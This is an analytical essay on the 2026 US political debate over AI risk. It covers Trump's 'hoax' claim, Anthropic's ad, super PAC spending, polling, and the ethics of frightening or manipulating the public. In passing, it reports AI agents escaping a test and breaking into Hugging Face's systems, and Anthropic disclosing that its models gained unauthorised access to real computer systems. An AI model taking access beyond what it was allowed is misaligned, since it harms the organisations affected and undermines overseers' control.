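On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax. He compared it to the investigation into his first campaign's ties with Russia. With that comparison, he signaled to his supporters whom to distrust without making an argument about AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the fears are exaggerated, though they don't call them a hoax. They argue that inventions change society only as fast as people and institutions adopt them, which often takes decades and leaves time to correct mistakes. This is plausible for hospitals and courts. It is less reassuring about agents that escape a test, because they can affect organizations that never adopted them, as they did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

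Others accept that companies talk about catastrophe but doubt their reasons. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen compared the supporters of AI regulation to those of Prohibition. On this view, scientists who fear AI are like the Baptists, who sincerely thought alcohol was harmful, and executives who want rules that keep out competitors are like the bootleggers, who got rich from the ban. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has a similar worry. TVW, a Washington state public affairs channel, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what information people see.

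Regulation could favour large AI companies over small ones. OpenAI could easily afford a $5 million safety audit that would ruin a company with $6 million in the bank. But lawmakers can exempt small developers, and a ban on superintelligence would mostly restrict the largest companies.

The accusations also conflict with each other. Trump asked why AI companies want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would do that, the companies can't be asking for it in order to make money. Even if they had a selfish motive, their warnings could still be true, just as a smoke alarm company can profit from the fear of fire and be right that fires are dangerous.

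### Anthropic's commercial

In July 2026, Anthropic showed a commercial during a World Cup quarter-final that gave people a good reason to suspect that warnings about AI are marketing. The commercial, with the tagline "There's hope in hard questions," shows people asking, "Can AI be trusted?" and "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes the accompanying images, which include a burning house and a cemetery with hundreds of headstones.

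Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) says the company asked 52,000 Americans about their hopes and concerns and will publicly report what it does about them. Landymore thought the company was trying to look like the industry's good guys, and Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* made much the same criticism. Sam Altman wrote that he had mistaken the commercial for satire, but his motives are also mixed because he runs Anthropic's main rival.

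Anthropic's leaders could believe everything in the commercial and still profit from it, because businesses will pay for an AI model they trust. The company has also done things that could hurt its business. Less than three weeks after the commercial, it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It also gave money to a group that wants stricter rules, though those rules might hurt its competitors more. Supporting a law that stopped its own next model would be better evidence that the company is sincere.

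Only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to the Gallup poll described earlier. People who think executives will say anything to sell a product have little reason to believe either their warnings or their promises of cures. Campaigners often quote the warnings as admissions against the executives' own interest, but distrustful listeners may take them as more advertising.

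### Who pays for political advertising

Two networks of political groups spent most of the AI-related money in the 2026 midterms. Both rely on super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts to influence elections but must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | National rules that don't "constrain" innovation | Stricter safeguards on AI |
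| Main known donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; Andreessen's firm and its founders | Anthropic ($40 million); Amodei ($1 million) |
| Raised | $125 million | More than $80 million by the end of June |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Committee for Democratic voters | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republican voters | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

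The figures for the first network's income come from election filings, which Koltai (2026) examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, along with more than 300 online video advertising campaigns. The second network is harder to check because Public First Action, the non-profit at its centre, doesn't have to name its donors. Koltai could trace only about $24 million from the non-profit to its three super PACs, compared with the $63 million in midterm spending that NDTV Profit reports from the network's own figures. The rest may have gone on other kinds of advertising or come from other donors.

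Anthropic probably gave no more than two-fifths of Public First Action's money, though Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it gave half of the non-profit's $80 million. The group had already announced $80 million in June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), when Anthropic had given only $20 million. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which would bring the total to at least $100 million.

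Anthropic (2026) states that the group can't use Anthropic's money to influence the election of any candidate. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported in April that most people had expected the first donation to pay for election advertisements. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because the group can pay for public education with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donations on elections. OpenAI told WIRED that it had given nothing to the other network, Leading the Future, but its president and his wife had given $25 million.

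### Advertisements that don't mention AI

Neither network used most of its election advertising to argue about AI. Koltai describes a Think Big advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA". American Mission, funded by the same donors, called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The Public First committees likewise promoted one Texas candidate to Trump's admirers and another to his critics. None of these four advertisements mentions AI.

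The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that committees funded by the cryptocurrency industry and by supporters of Israel also tend to avoid mentioning their donors' main subject. Mentioning it would remind voters who was paying.

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York in which Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, ran for Congress. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

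Leading the Future may have lost more from the victory than it spent on it. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned plans to give the group another $25 million. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days that month, which its organisers credited to a backlash against the industry's spending.

Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. He and the observers he interviewed think this is because the industry realised how unpopular AI had become. The low share may also reflect Leading the Future's view, reported in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, that money has more influence in primaries.

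Candidates who win with this money don't always do what the donors want. McAdams now calls for federal guardrails. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

The donors may not need much loyalty, though. As a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out, a law on AI needs 60 votes in the Senate, so its opponents can win by persuading 41 senators to do nothing. They don't have to make the public like AI. Campaigns for a ban have a much harder task, since they need enough public pressure to get a law through both houses and past the president.

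### Advertisements that do

Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, makes a public case for the industry. Its advertisements ask people to help America "beat China" by giving their contact details. By March 2026 it claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on the advertisements that recruited them, or about a dollar each. These supporters may have done nothing except fill in a form. Transformer notes that Public First Action's pitch is also misleading, because it presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor was a technology company worth $380 billion.

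Build American AI also paid influencers for posts. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, a summary of WIRED's investigation, reports that the first posts praised American AI and later ones warned about China. The Insider, a Russian news site, adds that marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video. A sample script had the influencer say that China might get her children's data.

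Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share articles favourable to the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts didn't disclose any payment. Model Republic, a watchdog that criticises AI companies, inferred most of the payments from patterns in the posts. Campaigners for a ban also pay people with large audiences, as ControlAI did with the science programme SciShow. Neither side is wrong to pay, but viewers need to know about the payment to judge a messenger's motives.

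### Whether optimistic messages work

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, published by the labour economics institute IZA, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested an optimistic and a pessimistic message about AI on 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, others read that AI might use as much electricity as a whole country, and a control group read neither. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each message changed the average answer compared with the control group.

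| Question | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | +1.8 (may be chance) | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2 (may be chance) | +5.4 |
| Should the government subsidise AI-run heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's summary that positive messages lowered support for regulation. The researchers tested only for a change in the direction they had predicted, which makes a result easier to establish. Even so, support fell by 4.2 points, and chance would produce a drop at least that large about 7 percent of the time. When the text cited a news article instead of a scientific study, the drop was 6 points, which chance would produce about 3 percent of the time. The rules were also environmental, so the result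 may not apply to safety tests.

If the drop is real, it is small. Average support for stricter rules would have fallen from about 42 in the control group to about 37. In the 2024 experiment with full articles, an article about AI's benefits made people like AI more but didn't reduce their support for federal regulation. Optimistic messages seem to be better at winning support for subsidies than at turning people against rules.

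The negative message also lowered people's hopes for humanity, while the positive one barely raised them. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the positive text was about buildings and the negative one was about AI in general. But people who read about efficient buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot, so some of their goodwill extended to other kinds of AI.

People who advertise AI have become wary of sounding too cheerful. In Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?*, a strategist whose agency has worked for Anthropic says that being very positive about AI alienates "quite a lot of people". Another recommends describing what a product does without using the word "AI". These are professional opinions, not experimental results, but they fit the responses of the Engagious focus groups, which doubted the industry's promises about health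 and the economy.

Audiences may find specific optimistic claims more believable than general ones. Brodeur's participants read about a specific saving, with percentages and a source, while the focus groups heard that AI would improve almost everything. If this explains the difference, the industry's best response to the campaigns would be to advertise particular benefits, preferably ones that people can already see.

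### How a new issue divides by party

When an issue is new, most people don't know which answer their party prefers. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people who follow politics closely are the first to learn what leaders think, and mostly accept what their own side's leaders say. Attentive people in both parties shift their opinions in the same direction while leaders agree, but divide by party once leaders disagree, and others gradually follow them.

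An experiment published by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen in 2003 shows how strong this influence can be. He asked students to judge a welfare policy, and varied how generous it was and which party he said supported it. Liberal students preferred even a harsh policy if they thought Democrats supported it, and conservatives preferred even a generous one if they thought Republicans did. Most of them believed they had judged the policy on its merits.

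In 2025, opinion on AI was hardly divided by party. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* describes a Pew poll in which about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In September 2026, Trump voters and Harris voters still differed only modestly in how dangerous they thought AI was. Blaze Media reports that in the Politico poll, 61 percent on the right and 72 percent on the left saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

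People on the left and right differed more about what to do. In the same poll, 58 percent on the left wanted a pause. On the right, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted development to continue. Trump called the danger a hoax on the second of the poll's three days, so many people had probably answered before they heard him. Boston 25 News reports that in the AP-NORC poll about ten days later, roughly three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

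These three polls can't show whether the party division grew as Trump took sides, although the gaps of zero, 14 and about 25 points suggest it did. The polls asked different questions, and Politico's grouped people by their vote rather than their party. A stable national total wouldn't rule out a growing division either, because Democrats could become more worried while Republicans became less worried.

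Even if the trend is real, the change may have come from some Democrats turning against AI because Trump promotes it, rather than from Republicans. Two-thirds of Americans disapprove of how he has handled AI. Most people in both parties still want the government to keep AI under human control, but Republicans care more than Democrats about economic growth and competing with China, which are Trump's stated reasons for not slowing down.

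### Sanders and Bannon on the same side

Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump with a large conservative audience, signed a statement calling for a prohibition. A Republican who listens to Bannon can support a ban without feeling that she has joined the left. According to Zaller's theory, conflicting messages from her own side should make her less likely to change her opinion in either direction.

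But many more Republicans hear from Trump than from Bannon, and for some of them, Sanders's support is a reason to oppose the bill. Democrats also have less reason to share the issue with Republicans now that they have won the midterms by running against technology companies. Miller and colleagues quote Representative Greg Casar, the bill's House sponsor, as saying that the new Democratic majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Republicans may take that as an attack on their party's donors.

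The two AI networks may have accidentally delayed party division over AI. They support candidates in both parties with advertisements that don't mention AI, so voters who learn about politics mainly from advertising haven't learned a party line on it. Party loyalty on the issue is still weak, with only about half of each party's supporters telling AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better.

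Bannon has probably slowed the division somewhat, but the autumn polls suggest that he hasn't prevented it. Researchers could test his influence by telling some Republicans about Trump's position, some about Bannon's and some about both, then asking them all whether they support a ban. If those who heard about both were no more supportive than those who heard only about Trump, the campaigns would gain little Republican support from their alliance with Bannon.

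### What "super intelligence" now means

Trump has also changed the vocabulary of the debate. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported on 22 September that official documents would call AI "super intelligence". A week later, Trump said the word "artificial" reminded him of fake news. Hindustan Times' *‘Far bigger than internet’: Trump doubles down on renaming AI ‘superintelligence’* quotes him calling the technology "supreme" intelligence and far bigger than the internet.

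By 8 October Trump was calling anyone who said "AI" the enemy, though his own White House still used the term, as Scribner (2026) pointed out in *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"*. His order applies only to federal agencies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, and the courts limit how far he can press companies and newspapers to follow it.

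The new name could still hurt the campaigns. In September, the government launched a website that uses AI to answer questions about public services, and Trump called it "a super mind". If people think superintelligence means a tool like this, they will find it absurd to warn that it will kill everyone, and they will take a ban on it to be a ban on chatbots. A law can avoid this confusion by defining its terms, as Sanders and Casar's bill does with a threshold for computing power. A 60-second film has less room for definitions, so describing a system that nobody could switch off may be safer.

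The name might also help campaigners a little, because anyone who calls a technology supreme and bigger than the Industrial Revolution will find it hard to insist that fear of it is a hoax. Nobody appears to have measured either effect. Pollsters who ask about superintelligence will now have to define it, and a change in their results since September 2026 could reflect the word's new meaning rather than a change in people's views.

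## When it is right to shape what the public believes

Trump's new name for AI may give people a wrong idea of what campaigners want to ban. Campaigners can mislead the public too, even if everything they say is true. A misleading leaflet may be very persuasive, so experiments on which messages persuade people can't show which ones are honest.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons and letting them judge. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the traditional definition of deception, which is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. People can deceive without lying, either by staying silent or by paltering, which is making a true statement in order to suggest something false. For example, Quinnipiac found that 77 percent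 of Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop. A campaign would be paltering if it printed that figure beside the name of its own bill to make readers think that 77 percent support the bill.

Manipulation is harder to define. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes it as a way of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do, but a good argument can do that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most of the more precise definitions into three families. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses people's reasoning, for example by influencing them without their noticing. Others think it is trickery that leads people to false beliefs or unsuitable emotions. Still others think it is pressure short of force, such as nagging. Each view leaves out some clear cases. People notice when they are being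 nagged, for example, and peer pressure can work without trickery.

According to the philosopher Claudia Mills, these cases are morally alike because the manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it gets the result.

These accounts suggest three tests for a campaign's message:

- The belief test: does the speaker believe the claim?
- The reasons test: does the message help people judge the reasons for the claim?
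- The disclosure test: would the message still work if people knew its purpose?

The tests are rough guides. A sincere speaker can pass the belief test without checking the facts, and a joke at the start of a speech fails the reasons test but does no harm.

### Leading with jobs or children

Suppose an organiser whose main aim is to prevent human extinction gives Dana, the nurse from Ohio, a leaflet about nurses losing shifts to software. He passes the belief test if he thinks that this will happen and that it matters. The political theorist Keith Dowding would set a similar condition for persuasion in a democracy, that people should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. An organiser who privately thinks lost shifts are trivial would fail.

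The results of the other tests depend on what he asks Dana to do. The leaflet helps her judge a rule about software in hospitals, and she would probably sign a petition for that rule even if she knew what he worried about most. But the leaflet has no information about superintelligence. If he counts her signature as support for a ban, she could reasonably feel he had tricked her.

The organiser might reply that nobody in politics lists all their motives. A senator who wants cleaner air because of climate change may talk about asthma instead. The organiser might add that every leaflet has to begin with something, so he can't avoid stressing one concern over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for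 a job out of the door. Likewise, the need to start somewhere doesn't excuse choosing an opening meant to keep Dana from noticing the ban.

Some campaigners think the public's concerns about AI have one cause. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that worries about jobs, children and data centres are "symptoms" of a group of billionaires having too much power and no guardrails. An organiser who believes this isn't hiding his real concern when he starts with jobs. But McCoy's argument connects jobs to corporate power better than to the alignment problem, since even a company that answered to the public could lose control of its AI.

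The organiser should mention extinction before he uses Dana's name, phone number or money to prevent it, though he doesn't have to do so in his first sentence. The Future of Life Institute's films about children and work roughly meet this standard, because anyone who looks up the institute can find its demand for a prohibition, though few viewers will. The super PACs' advertisements that don't mention AI are worse, because they might well stop working if voters knew why the donors had paid for them.

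### Saying that everyone will die

MIRI's campaign website warns that AI "will very likely kill everyone". Yudkowsky and Soares have argued this at such length that they evidently believe it, so they pass the belief test. An activist who privately puts the risk at 20 percent but tells a crowd that they are all certain to die fails it. Having no opinion is no excuse under the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception. A man who convinces a woman that a bridge is safe, when he has no idea whether it is, has deceived her if it turns out to be dangerous.

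MIRI has more trouble passing the reasons test because experts disagree widely about the risk. In 2023, the typical AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at about 5 percent. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Someone who hears only that everyone will die can't take that disagreement into account.

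Other people who are very worried express some doubt, and doing so need not stop them from making drastic demands. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term and said that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) says extinction could be "more likely than not" but is "not guaranteed", and still calls for an international ban on more powerful AI.

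Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain would be dishonest to say only that it might happen, and Soares could object that such a hedged warning also sounds half-hearted. He can instead give his own view at full strength, then add that many experts think the risk is much lower and explain why he thinks they are wrong. A cinema advertisement may not have room for this, but the website does.

Certainty may also affect what listeners think they are entitled to do. Someone who is sure that a company is about to kill his family may regard violence as self-defence. John Sherman, who warns the public about extinction, once told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Clips of this appeared about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety hired him, and the center then parted with him. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that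 people would want to shut the race down. Transformer's article on the episode also notes that decades of warnings about climate change have led to little violence against oil executives. So a dire message doesn't reliably make people violent, but campaigners who use one have good reason to condemn violence at the same time.

Trump's claim that the danger from AI is a hoax does no better on the reasons test. It too hides the disagreement among experts, and he gave less argument for it than Yudkowsky and Soares give for their claim.

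### Frightening people

An emotion can be a reasonable response to the facts. Robert Noggle describes manipulation as trickery, and on his account an appeal to emotion is manipulative when the emotion doesn't suit the situation. Frightening people about a real danger therefore need not be manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, for example, don't seem manipulative even when smokers already know the facts.

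Frightening people becomes harder to defend when campaigners stop caring whether the fear is justified. The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks people manipulate others when they try to influence them without caring whether their method shows them any reasons. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, told other creators that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". By Klenk's standard, Spartz manipulates his viewers if he chooses a story only for that emotion, but should not be doing so if he also chooses it because it explains something true about AI. The title of one video that ControlAI made with a creator, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", exaggerates how much a viewer can achieve in 17 seconds.

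The disclosure test is easier to pass. A health campaign can admit that it wants to scare smokers, and its pictures will still scare them.

Even an honest warning can cause distress. Fortune's AI reporter complained that another "doomsday AI post" had left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next" (Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). This was her impression rather than a measurement. But a very small effect on each person adds up when the audience is large. If 10 million people saw a film and one in 10,000 slept badly for a month because of it, the film would have caused 1,000 months of bad sleep. (The numbers are invented.)

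Campaigners can reply that adults have a right to know about a danger, and that a good doctor doesn't hide a diagnosis because it is upsetting. This is a strong point, but a doctor also answers questions, offers treatment, and lets the patient decide how much to hear. A street poster does none of this, and children and anxious people will see it too. The comparison supports telling adults the truth and giving them something useful to do about it, but not frightening as many people as possible. If the theory of fear appeals is right, that second step should also make the warning work better.

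### Paying someone else to carry the message

When a campaign pays someone to speak for it, the belief test should apply to the speaker, because the campaign is relying on that person's credibility. Hank Green, who doubts that AI would kill us, would have failed the test if he had presented extinction as his own fear in the video that ControlAI sponsored. A presenter can pass by disclosing the payment and presenting the sponsor's views as the sponsor's. Green has also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so his regular viewers hear several opinions.

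Money can also influence what people talk about without changing what they say about it. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required creators to devote 60 percent of their content during that time to AI's effects on society. The creators may have believed everything they said, but a follower who didn't know about the fellowship would probably have concluded that they had become interested in AI on their own.

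American consumer rules require people who are paid to recommend a product to disclose the payment. The law treats political causes differently, so a campaign should insist on disclosure whether or not the law requires it. The presenter should mention the payment aloud near the start of a video, because many viewers never read the description under it.

Paying religious or community leaders is more delicate. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which vary between relationships. Viewers expect a YouTube channel to have sponsors, but a congregation expects its pastor to preach what she believes. If a campaign paid her for a sermon on superintelligence and she said so, nobody would be deceived, but people might reasonably wonder about her other sermons. A campaign could avoid this by paying for a public meeting at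 the church and inviting someone who disagrees. Sherman wants an "army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk about AI in their own communities. That is unobjectionable if the campaign has convinced these people rather than secretly hired them.

Campaigners could object that their own staff are paid too, but a ControlAI employee who introduces herself as one has already told her audience who pays her. They could also object that disclosure would put honest groups at a disadvantage, because the industry's influencers often hide their payments. But if a paid message stops working once people know about the payment, it relied on their ignorance. The industry's secrecy is a good reason for campaigners to expose its payments, but not to hide their own.

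### The duty to warn

If the danger is real, silence could be much worse than causing distress. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price names a basic principle of risk management that he thinks even experts overlook: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

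Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. By Price's rough calculation, commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He thinks no one should accept a higher risk than that from a technology that could wipe out humanity.

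Price thinks that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction need a much stronger case than those who want to take it seriously. Similarly, an emergency room treats many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. In a text published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician Andrew Leigh adds that even a small probability of extinction matters more because extinction would destroy all future human welfare.

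Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares AI to air travel, saying that almost nobody would stay calm if Boeing's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about how much risk people will tolerate, but a one-in-ten estimate for AI is mostly judgement, whereas aircraft engineers can base their estimates on millions of flights.

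Price argues for taking the risk seriously, which could mean only that experts study it and governments prepare. Alarming the public needs a further argument, because alarm has costs and may not help. If p is the probability of extinction and e is the chance that a warning prevents it, the warning saves an average of

8 billion × p × e lives.

Suppose e is one in a million. If p is 5 percent, the warning saves 400 lives on average, which is probably worth causing some public worry. If p is one in 10 million, Price's limit for acceptable risk, the warning saves less than a thousandth of a life on average, so a risk slightly above that limit can be unacceptable and still not justify frightening the public.

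One worry is that such reasoning could justify alarm about anything. Yudkowsky himself named the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill an enormous number of people by magic if you refuse. You don't believe him, but however small you think the chance is that he could do it, he can raise the number of victims until handing over the wallet seems the better bet.

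Price replies that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. This works against the mugger, who has no expertise, but it is less decisive when experts disagree, as they do about AI. The principle can also support both sides. An opponent of a ban could claim that only superintelligence would save us from an engineered plague, so the ban itself might lead to extinction. We then have to compare the two probabilities, and setting a low bar for each doesn't help us do that.

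Experts can take a frightening claim seriously without alarming everyone. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists rightly reviewed the danger and found no reason for alarm, because cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. Nobody has a similar answer for superintelligence, and companies are trying to build it anyway. That is a good reason to warn the public as well as officials, provided that the warning is honest about the odds.

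Even a danger this large is a weak justification for manipulation. Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, for example when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But the interrogator knows there is a bomb and has no better way to find it. Campaigners don't know that AI will kill everyone or that a misleading video would prevent it, and they could use honest messages instead. Marc Andreessen, who thinks slowing AI down will cause deaths, could justify manipulation on the same grounds.

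### Changing people's values

Changing what people care about seems to need a stronger justification than changing their opinion of a bill. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience helps explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes such an experience as one that both teaches people something they could not have known without it and changes their preferences and goals. Paul's main example is having a first child. Religious and ideological conversions may also be transformative, as might the spiritual training that some people hope will make AI safer.

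If a campaign persuades Dana to support a bill, she can later use the values she already had to decide whether supporting it was a mistake. But if a retreat changes her values, she will judge the retreat by her new ones. She may be grateful, but she might have been just as content if she had never gone. Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves* that legal scholars' usual test of whether a policy makes people better off "as judged by themselves" gives no single answer in such cases.

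Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. His rich future self might be happy with the change, but that wouldn't answer the young man's objection.

In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) argues that people have a right to discover who they will become, so others need good reasons to stop them from choosing a transformative experience. According to the University of Cambridge, he thinks interfering with someone's decision to go to university requires much stronger reasons than interfering with their decision to eat a cheeseburger. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, a 2025 reply, denies that such a right explains when interference is wrong.

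Akhlaghi's argument protects people who want to go on a retreat, but campaigns more often involve people who don't. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues that people have a right to refuse transformative experiences, even though many supposed moral duties would require such a change. If he is right, a campaigner may invite people to become less competitive but may not treat them as wrongdoers for declining. This right would also rule out changing people without telling them, because they can't refuse a change they don't know about.

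A supporter of inner change could answer that schools, employers and advertisers shape people's values all the time, usually without asking. If campaigners held back, values would still change, perhaps for the worse. That is true, but it is a reason to examine what schools and advertisers do as well. As a safeguard, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested taking big decisions in small steps that people can reverse. Her example is a couple who live together before they marry. A weekend course that tells people beforehand how it has changed others, and lets them leave at any time, is much easier to defend than a compulsory programme for schoolchildren.

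Nobody seems entitled to choose values for the whole public. A pope can tell Catholics how to live because they can leave the Church, while a donor who paid to put his philosophy into every school would be choosing for families who never agreed to it. Governments teach some values, such as honesty and tolerance, but voters can replace the government. Campaigners for an AI ban can mostly avoid choosing values for the public, since people already want their children to survive.

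### Who may speak for everyone

Both superintelligence and a ban on it would affect everyone, yet a small number of people have most of the influence over the debate. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, are among the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and The Inquirer reports that they also invested early in Anthropic. They may have the best intentions, but people who hear a message these donors paid for should know about the investment.

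Small groups have a right to argue for unpopular causes. Twelve men founded the committee that began the campaign against the British slave trade in 1787, and they would have been wrong to wait for a majority. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence also have to persuade legislators, whom voters can remove. A company that built superintelligence could impose the risk on everyone without asking anybody, so it has a weaker claim to act for the public than the campaigners.

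Money still gives some people far more chance to be heard than others. Dana has the same vote as a donor, but she can't spend $8 million on films. Merve Hickok, president of the non-profit Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks the money going to rival camps has polarised the field and weakened policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Publishing donors' names would let people discount what they hear, but it wouldn't give Dana any more chance to be heard.

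People outside the United States have even less say. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded the organisation behind the Frame Fellowship, complains that people like him are missing from discussions of AI safety and asks, "how do you know how I feel?" An American law could determine whether superintelligence gets built, but Indians can't vote for the legislators who would pass it.

### Citizens' assemblies

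A citizens' assembly gives a few ordinary people much more influence and time to think. Organisers choose members at random, usually adjusting the selection so the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts and advocates on different sides, question them, discuss the matter over several weekends and vote on recommendations.

Ireland's assembly on abortion, which met in 2016 and 2017, had 99 members and a chair. In its final votes, 64 percent favoured allowing abortion early in pregnancy for any reason. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The similar figures don't prove that the assembly persuaded the country, because opinion had already been changing.

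An assembly does much better on the reasons test than a 60-second film, since members can ask Soares why he is so sure and then hear Arvind Narayanan explain why he isn't. A frightening story is also less persuasive when people have an hour to ask questions about it, and members would soon find out if an advocate was mainly interested in something else.

The organisers have a lot of power, though, because they choose the speakers and the question. An assembly asked how to regulate AI may never consider whether to ban superintelligence. A random sample of 99 people can also differ from the public by about 10 percentage points by chance. The rest of the public doesn't go through the same discussions, either. In 2004 an assembly in British Columbia recommended a new voting system almost unanimously. About 58 percent of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, just short of the required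 60 percent, and only 39 percent did in a second referendum in 2009.

Mass persuasion and assemblies could complement each other. Governments rarely call an assembly on a subject nobody is talking about, so campaigners may have to get the public's attention first. The Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence prohibited until there is "strong public buy-in", and support from a well-run assembly would be better evidence of buy-in than a poll of people who have barely thought about the subject. Campaigners who trust their arguments should welcome an assembly, even though it might decide against them.

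### Using AI to persuade people

AI systems may soon do much of the persuading. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An AI model can also talk to far more people at once than a canvasser, and it doesn't get tired.

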